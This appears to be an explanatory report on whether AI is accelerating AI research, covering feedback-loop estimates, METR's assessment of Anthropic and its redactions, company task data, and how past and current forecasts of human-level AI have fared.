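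loop strength = efficiency gained from research × capability gained from efficiency × research effort gained from capability

If the result is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even if the company adds no more people or computing power. If it is below 1, each pass through the loop adds less than the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first link at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing for experiments have all roughly tripled each year. They estimate the second at 6.5, which means that doubling either training compute or efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points. Hardly anyone has measured the third. For the loop to reach a strength of 1, the third link must be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

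Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive, and fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9% a point. That gives a loop strength of about 0.6, so the researchers concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

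If the feedback has a strength of 0.6, a discovery that makes algorithms 10% more efficient leads to a further gain of 6% through AI's help, then 3.6%, and so on, for a total of about 25%. The same multiplication applies to growth in money, staff and chips. If these kept growing at their old rates, progress could eventually settle at about 2.5 times its old pace without the loop ever sustaining itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the same feedback with a "reproduction number" like an epidemic's, also concludes that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that a system can pass the threshold for self-amplification before any acceleration is visible. We therefore can't tell from a doubling in the pace of progress which side of the threshold a company is on.

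Small changes in the inputs can reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the average return of 9% a point would exceed it. The return may also have risen recently. If staff had become 1.5 times as productive over the first 10 points and the rest of the fourfold gain had come in the last 6, the recent return would be about 18% a point.

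Other corrections would lower the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Labour is also only one input to research. If salaries are about a third of research costs, as one of their sources estimates, making staff four times as productive raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold. That is 3% a point, far below either threshold. The calculation is most useful for identifying which numbers matter.

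A loop that passes the threshold can also weaken again. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Experiments may be a tighter limit, since they took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. AI progress might also speed up only on easily checked work, such as optimising code, and stay slow on everything else. Scores on research benchmarks would then rise much faster than economic output.

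### What Anthropic has measured itself

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Tom's Hardware also reported that Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. It reported that in a recurring test of making training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview raised it about 52-fold in April 2026. These figures are self-reported and unaudited, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

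Anthropic has also tested research judgement, which is harder to score. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and the share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the work goes.

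Surveys ask staff about speed directly, but the answers are hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict interpretation of a fourfold productivity gain, under which Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having every technical employee work four times as fast without them, including in meetings and while thinking. The author considers a gain that large very unlikely.

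METR (2026) also criticized an earlier Anthropic survey, which it reviewed in May. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and METR thought the company's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, a smaller gain than Anthropic's staff had claimed. People can even be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a METR experiment from early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

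### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside check so far. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people did the work and held about fifteen interviews. METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

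METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's team had some disagreements but still believed that the rate had doubled.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It grew 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The choice of starting date alone can change the estimate greatly. In Anthropic's April analysis, the growth rate rose 1.9-fold if the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3-fold if it began with Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months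 later.

The estimated acceleration also depends on the accuracy of the earlier rate. Growth of 28.5 points a year is 1.9 times a baseline of 15, but only 1.6 times a baseline of 18. Anthropic's baseline may have been too low, because the company was partly catching up with its competitors. When METR included models from all developers, it found that growth had sped up by a factor of only 1.4. METR considered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case its own record would presumably be the better guide.

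Unreleased models contributed to the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4 and which finished training between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. The public ECI may have still looked close to its trend in September partly because these models were unreleased. Outsiders can't yet test the models that produced the difference between 1.7 and 1.9.

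### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Anthropic could still have sped up by hiring more people, running more experiments or buying better data. METR thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, summarises an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. They found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration, but left open how much came from AI. METR had better data, but the analysis behind its 80% figure isn't public, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

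Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to another cause, reasoning models. These appeared about a year before METR's baseline period ended, so their arrival alone can't explain why Anthropic sped up after October 2025. Continued improvements in training them might explain some of the speedup.

Staff gave much larger estimates of AI's help. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, people using the best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double the estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought.

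Even if the answer of 12 is accurate, overall progress may only have doubled in speed. In a ten-week project, for example, people might work for five weeks and wait for experiments for the other five. If AI makes the people 12 times as fast, their part takes less than half a week, but the whole project still takes about 5.4 weeks, which is only 1.8 times as fast. The larger the share of time spent waiting, the less it matters whether staff are 12 or 100 times as productive. To go much faster, Anthropic would have to shorten or skip experiments.

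METR saw no convincing evidence that algorithms, data or computing would be a serious bottleneck within the next 12 months. But its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and the AI newsletter thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. For now, AI mostly assists researchers. METR understood that AI could not yet make very significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although staff described early signs that it might.

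### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal. It added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another group with the same access might have reached a different figure.

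Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day of publication. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, "but it’s hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

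Anthropic had given lower figures in public before METR's study. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called that more likely too high than too low, but said the speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in its public assessment because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

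These figures look more contradictory than they are, because they measure different things:

| Estimate | What it compares | Causes it includes |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 | METR's judgement of Anthropic's current pace against its pace in March 2024 to October 2025 | All |
| 1.9 | Growth of Anthropic's index after October 2025 against earlier growth | All |
| 1.7 | The same, without the newest unreleased models | All |
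| Just under 2 | Anthropic's private August estimate of its pace against what it would be without AI | AI only |
| 12 | Staff's own output with AI against their output without it | AI only |

To compare METR's doubling with Anthropic's August figure, we have to remove the part that didn't come from AI. If AI supplied 80% of the extra progress, then AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast if the causes add, or 2^0.8 (about 1.7) times as fast if they multiply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also estimates 1.7. So the overall pace could have doubled while AI's own contribution remained below a doubling, as Anthropic said in August. An estimate of "at least 1.5" is also compatible with that.

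METR and Anthropic disagreed about emphasis. METR thought the public August report understated the acceleration, and that "about two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Because the estimates are uncertain and close to two, a company's statement that it has probably not reached a doubling is compatible with an outside reviewer's statement that it may have.

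### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam's evidence comes from other companies. OpenAI published monthly success rates for its agents on internal tasks of different lengths in September 2026, then revised and extended them in November. Google released a similar chart for a single period with Gemini 4 Argon. Naam estimates from these data that the 80% time horizon is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons that people infer from the models' ECI scores are much longer, at about six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long).

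Little of that gap comes from converting index scores into hours. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* converted Claude Mythos Preview's score into an 80% horizon of around 6 hours. METR's chart later showed about 4 hours, so the converted figure was about 50% too high. But 4 hours is still 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's, even though Mythos Preview is older than some of the models OpenAI and Google were using. Most of the difference must come from the tasks and from how people measure success.

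Unlike METR's well-specified tasks, a company researcher's request may be ambiguous or impossible, and the agent's software tools may break. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for such failures. The adjustment is fair for measuring what the model can do, but a researcher who needs the work finished still has to deal with ambiguous requests and broken tools.

The human times differ as well. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast as the newcomers whom METR times. If the company figures reflect how long their own researchers would take, a job that counts as two hours for METR could count as 12 minutes at OpenAI. At most, this would reduce the gaps of 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. The companies' task lengths are probably estimates, since the companies are unlikely to have had people redo many finished tasks just to time them.

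Human help matters more for interpreting the company figures. On METR's suite, an agent works alone until a program scores its answer. At OpenAI, a researcher can notice a mistake and redirect the agent, so the success rate depends on whether tasks completed with such help count as successes. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks by themselves, which puts the 50% horizon at around two hours. An agent that is reliable only on tasks of up to 16 minutes can therefore still finish many much longer ones.

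An agent can also save a good deal of time on short tasks. If a researcher gives it 40 tasks a day that would each take her 15 minutes, and it gets 32 right, it saves her eight hours of work before checking. If each result takes three minutes to check, she spends two hours checking and still saves six. If each took 12 minutes, she would save nothing. Short horizons at 80% reliability are thus compatible with METR's finding that AI assistance had greatly accelerated Anthropic's research. They are better evidence against the idea that these companies could soon leave long projects to AI without supervision.

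Naam's second claim, that the gap is widening, would undermine the benchmark trends more if it were true. OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than implied by METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario, an influential forecast of rapid AI progress. But a few months is a short period, and researchers don't give agents the same tasks every month. For example, if 80% of requests are easy and agents succeed on 90% of those and 40% of the hard ones, their overall success rate is 80%. If the agents later improve to 95% and 55%, but researchers now trust them with more difficult work and only 30% of requests are easy, the overall rate falls to 67%. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove this problem, because two one-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

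The bias can also go the other way. Researchers learn which requests are hopeless and stop making them, which raises the success rate even if the agents haven't improved. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving each new model the same sample of old requests, although a person would have to judge some of the results.

### What companies would have to publish

Company records cover the messy work that benchmarks leave out, so they are better evidence of how useful AI is at these companies now. But they are harder to turn into a trend, because each company chooses what to release, and so far they have released different things. Anthropic publishes an index of capabilities and the share of research that Claude leads, while OpenAI and Google publish success rates by task length. Naam thinks Anthropic should follow OpenAI's example, especially since it redacted the strongest evidence in METR's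 study.

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could share without revealing much about their methods. These include how quickly algorithmic efficiency is growing, how companies split research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found almost no data on spending on agents. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026, but the significance of this growth depends on the starting share. If the share rose from 0.01% to 1%, agents would still be a minor use of that computing, while a rise from 0.5% to 50% would mean OpenAI had reorganised its research around them.

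To test whether experiments are the bottleneck, a company could randomly give some teams more computing power and others more staff, though that would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would hardly help, even very capable AI systems doing research would need many more chips to keep accelerating progress. The answers would be opinions, but several companies could use the same wording so that their answers could be compared. Nobody can tell whether the difference between 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI reflects the models, the tasks or the definition of success.

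## How past forecasts turned out and what forecasters now expect

People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Most of the early forecasts were far too optimistic. Since about 2016, however, forecasts of particular abilities have more often been too cautious, at least for work done on a computer.

### Forecasts from before 1971

Muehlhauser traced many of the earliest predictions to their original sources. Some leading researchers really were very optimistic. In the 1957 lecture that contained his chess forecast, Simon also predicted that machines would handle the whole range of human problems "in a visible future". In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

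The mathematician I. J. Good repeatedly revised his forecasts of machine intelligence. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected an explosion in machine intelligence in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine more intelligent than any person around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962.

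Other famous quotations are less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. He denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article misspelled the name of the robot it was about, described demonstrations that the robot's builders said never happened, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later said that at the time he had shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, so it isn't clear what he believed in 1970.

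People also often quote Simon's 1960 claim that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face dealings with others. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant HLMI. The claim had proved wrong by 1980, however it is read, but Simon was right that rough surroundings would be hard for machines.

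The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was sceptical, arguing in 1965 that much of human thinking doesn't follow explicit rules. Muehlhauser found his criticism of the methods of the time largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. In 1961 Claude Shannon suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which no component had a simple job that anyone could describe. That is a fair description of a neural network. Both men were judging methods and gave no dates, which may be why their views held up better than Good's.

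The expert-system boom produced few failed HLMI forecasts because it focused on narrow products. Muehlhauser found a 1982 *Fortune* article that opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence with the Industrial Revolution, but most of the article was about how hard it was to build even simple programs.

### The 1972 survey and the collected predictions

A survey published in 1973 gives a better idea of ordinary opinion than the famous quotations do. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

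The first group was clearly wrong, since AI had not reached adult human intelligence by 1992. The second group's period ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and hardly anyone would say that AI had reached that level in general by then. So about three-fifths of the respondents were too optimistic, but the largest of the three groups was not. The respondents apparently gave no probabilities, so someone who thought there was a 55% chance by 1992 would have given the same answer as someone who was certain.

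In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI from a collection that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had commissioned. More than a third of the predictions placed it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions looked much like older ones that had already failed. This suggests that a prediction of human-level AI in 20 years is weak evidence on its own, because people have made that prediction regardless of what machines could do at the time.

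The collection is a poor sample of expert opinion. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of its forecasts by origin. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. These three groups account for 71% of the forecasts. (He counts 29 others, probably a mistake for 19, since 29 would bring the total to 75.) MIRI had ties to both the futurists and the website that published most of the interviews. Only three forecasts were made between 1971 and 1992, all by extrapolating computing power. People who expected human-level AI in the distant future, or never, also had less reason to publish a date.

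### What AI researchers predicted from 2016 to 2024

Later surveys asked for probabilities. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents consider whether this is feasible, not whether anyone would adopt the machines, and assume that science continues without major disruption. Each person gives three pairs of numbers, each a year and the probability of HLMI by then. The survey team fits a smooth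 curve through each person's three points, averages the curves and reports the year when the average reaches 50%.

Other respondents estimated when it would become feasible to fully automate every occupation, again regardless of whether the automation would be adopted. The respondent numbers for the first three surveys below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates for the last survey come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

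| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds that every occupation is automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | More than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had little effect on the answers.

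The researchers' views changed less than the thirteen-year shift suggests. In 2022 the average curve reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% for 2047. The researchers therefore raised the probability of HLMI by 2047 from about a third, or perhaps a little more, to a half. The curve for occupations is so flat that an even smaller change in probability can move its date by decades.

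ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' expectations about specific tasks far less than their views of AI as a whole. For 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the even-odds date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

The forecasts for these tasks are the easiest part of the surveys to check. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds that AI would write a good high-school essay by 2026, and language models did so about three years early. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within about six years, but none could by then. They expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. In late 2025, DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, well above the best human score.

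The largest errors in the later surveys were also in mathematics. In 2023 researchers expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top journals, and 27 years to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives about 2054 as the December 2024 survey's date for such problems. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that its AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Mathematicians may need years to confirm the proof, but Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October, so 2054 now looks far too late even if the prize claim fails.

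### Forecasts scored in 2025 and 2026

Some newer forecasts give precise numbers and early deadlines. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The panel includes computer scientists, economists and people from the technology industry. The institute also surveys the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting political and economic events.

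Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts and others with results from the following months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. Experts underestimated it less, and the institute has concluded that its median expert was underestimating progress on benchmarks. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most panelists', but AI reached 40% a year before that date and 94% by September 2026.

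| Forecast | Expected | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey: robot folds laundry like a shop assistant | About 2022 | Not reached by 2023 | Too fast |
| 2016 survey: AI matches the best Putnam entrants | About 2050 | Late 2025, according to DeepSeek | Much too slow |
| Most of the panel: METR's 80% time horizon reaches 3 hours | End of 2026 | April 2026 | Too slow |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too low |
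| *AI 2027*: yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too low |
| *AI 2027*: overall pace of progress | As in the scenario | 70–90% as fast | Slightly too fast |
| Most forecasters: large effects on GDP and employment | None yet | None yet | About right |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also underestimated how quickly benchmark scores can rise from a low level. If AI answers 2% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and its odds of success double every three months, the score rises to only 4% after three months but passes 70% after 21 months. A forecaster who expects two more percentage points every three months would predict 16%.

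The overall record looks more consistent than it is because so many of the forecasts cover the same 18 months. When progress runs faster than its long-term average, nearly everyone who expected the average guesses too low. If progress had slowed in 2025, the superforecasters would probably have looked wise. Still, the results show that caution about a new trend can lead forecasters to underestimate progress.

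Leaders of AI companies were the main group that predicted faster progress than occurred. Todd thinks they were only slightly off, because things they predicted within six months generally happened in six to eighteen. But eighteen months is three times as long as six, and if their longer forecasts are off by the same factor, something they expect in five years might take fifteen.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might come to automate AI research and then surpass people at everything. Many readers took it as a prediction that this would happen in 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later explained that 2027 was their mode, or single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think 2030 or later more likely than not.

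The scenario's authors were assessing their own forecast when they estimated that AI had moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. If that pace held for the 18 months after April 2025, AI was about two to five months behind the scenario by October 2026. Revenue was well ahead of it, but the household robots and economic upheaval that people associate with such scenarios had not arrived.

These results suggest that no single correction would work for every forecast. Early forecasters were far too optimistic about human-level AI as a whole, and later ones were too optimistic about some physical skills. Recent forecasters have been too pessimistic about mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answers. A forecast of human-level AI covers both the skills that forecasters have expected too early and those they have expected too late.

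### The dates people give now

The main current forecasts range from 2027 to the end of the century:

| Source and date of forecast | Event | Condition | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers good enough to replace a company's human ones | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a short list of tests | None | August 2028 |
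| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general AI system, including some robotics | None | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | HLMI | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Every occupation automatable | None stated | 2098 |

The panel's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), another term for roughly human-level AI, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median year of 2050 applies only if that happens. Half of 80% implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing would be later. This estimate is approximate because medians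 from a group don't combine exactly. The panel's definition is also demanding, since AI would have to outperform a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The panel's broader opinions have changed only a little. Between the first and eighth surveys, the share of experts who rated "technology of the century" as AI's most likely level of impact rose from 38% to 53%. But 74% of participants stayed within one point of their original forecast, even though AI was beating many of their benchmark forecasts.

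In late 2025 the institute reported that the average expert on its panel gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030 and 28% to "slow" progress, leaving 49% for a scenario in between. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* objected that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots would make coffee and load some dishwashers. No scenario described stagnation, so the options might have led people to expect faster progress.

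One of the panel's researchers replied that respondents were choosing the scenario closest to their expectations, so anyone who expected stagnation could choose "slow". Some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. A year later, the critic's objection looks weaker for software, since METR's tests suggest that AI can do much longer jobs, but still reasonable for household robots.

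The second objection was about what the percentages meant. The panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, rather than the probability of each scenario. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and is sure that everyone will agree about it afterwards. She then expects the share choosing "rapid" to be either 100% or zero, and could answer 23% by averaging the two possibilities or zero by giving the more likely one. The institute accepted the criticism and reworded the report, which now presents 23% as the expected share of panelists. The later AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for a probability directly.

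Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that its users seem unusually interested in AI, and that its definition of AGI is too strict in some ways and too loose in others. The definition includes a robotics requirement, which could delay the date AI meets it even if AI can do most remote office work. But AI could also pass all the tests without being able to carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas.

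The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, gives the earliest date in the table. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could then work with the world's best people. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

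The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes several ways AI could develop up to 2030, without predicting which will happen. Progress could slow or level off if data or energy runs short, continue at its current pace, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up AI research.

### Why some expect acceleration

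Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They then tried several ways of extending the recent data:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
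| Extend recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

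The five dates are close together but not independent. All the methods use recent data, much of it from Anthropic, and several depend directly on METR's estimate. Three of the methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late if that effect is strong. The February date becomes later if the model must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

The result also depends on how much one trusts a surprising measurement. If a model gave something a 4% chance and it seems to have happened, the model may be wrong, but so may the measurement. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. A forecaster who trusted the original 4% would then give only a 25% chance that the speed-up was real. Lifland and colleagues have good reason to doubt their old model, so the chance is probably higher.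 But by keeping only the runs that match 1.7, they treat the estimate as correct, even though METR would not have been surprised by a much smaller overall speed-up.

They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and acknowledged that the forecast might contain modelling errors. They also called for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. If companies or governments agreed to one, the forecast's main condition would no longer hold, so a later date than predicted wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong.

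### Why others expect slower progress

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives later dates, although its author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He lists several reasons why this could take longer than recent trends suggest.

One possibility is that AI lacks something that current tests don't reveal. An employee spends months learning how an office works, who knows what and which mistakes to avoid. A language model mostly starts each task afresh and relies on notes from earlier work. Better notes might solve the problem, but Alexander thinks AI might need a real ability to keep learning. METR's tasks would hardly detect this weakness, because METR compares AI with people who are also new to the work.

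Progress may also get harder as models approach the best human performance. Millions of people have written competent essays and programs, but few have made major discoveries, so models have fewer examples of discovery to learn from. In mathematics, models can learn from automatic checks of their answers instead, but something like a business strategy can't be checked this way.

A third reason is the supply of computing power, which Alexander expects to become a bottleneck around 2028. Training compute has grown fourfold a year and better algorithms have added a threefold gain, for a combined twelvefold gain each year. If budgets stopped growing, better chips alone would raise training compute only about 1.4-fold a year. Suppose AI's time horizon had been doubling every four months, at a pace that depended on the logarithm of the combined gain. With flat budgets and algorithms still improving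 threefold a year, the horizon would double every seven months. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so algorithmic gains might slow too. If they fell to 1.5-fold a year, doubling would take about thirteen months.

People who expect acceleration reply that AI could find better algorithms with fewer experiments. Alexander considers this one of the largest gaps in his own forecast, because nobody knows what happens when there is far more research talent than computing power. He thinks the feedback could either fade or become extremely fast.

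Putting AI to use may take much longer than building it, since companies have to reorganise work, train staff and satisfy regulators. Personal computers took about twenty years to spread through most jobs after becoming useful for them. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of being able to do 90% of them, and a 50% chance within ten. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance of exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030. They expected AI to become much more capable, but they also expected GDP, productivity and the share of people working or looking for work to stay close to historical trends.

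Finally, some people give weight to the poor record of past predictions that everything was about to change. That record is a reasonable starting point, and it would have justified doubt about Good's forecasts in the 1960s. But it includes no information about current systems, and relying on it would have given the wrong answer about mathematics in 2024.

### Why the dates differ

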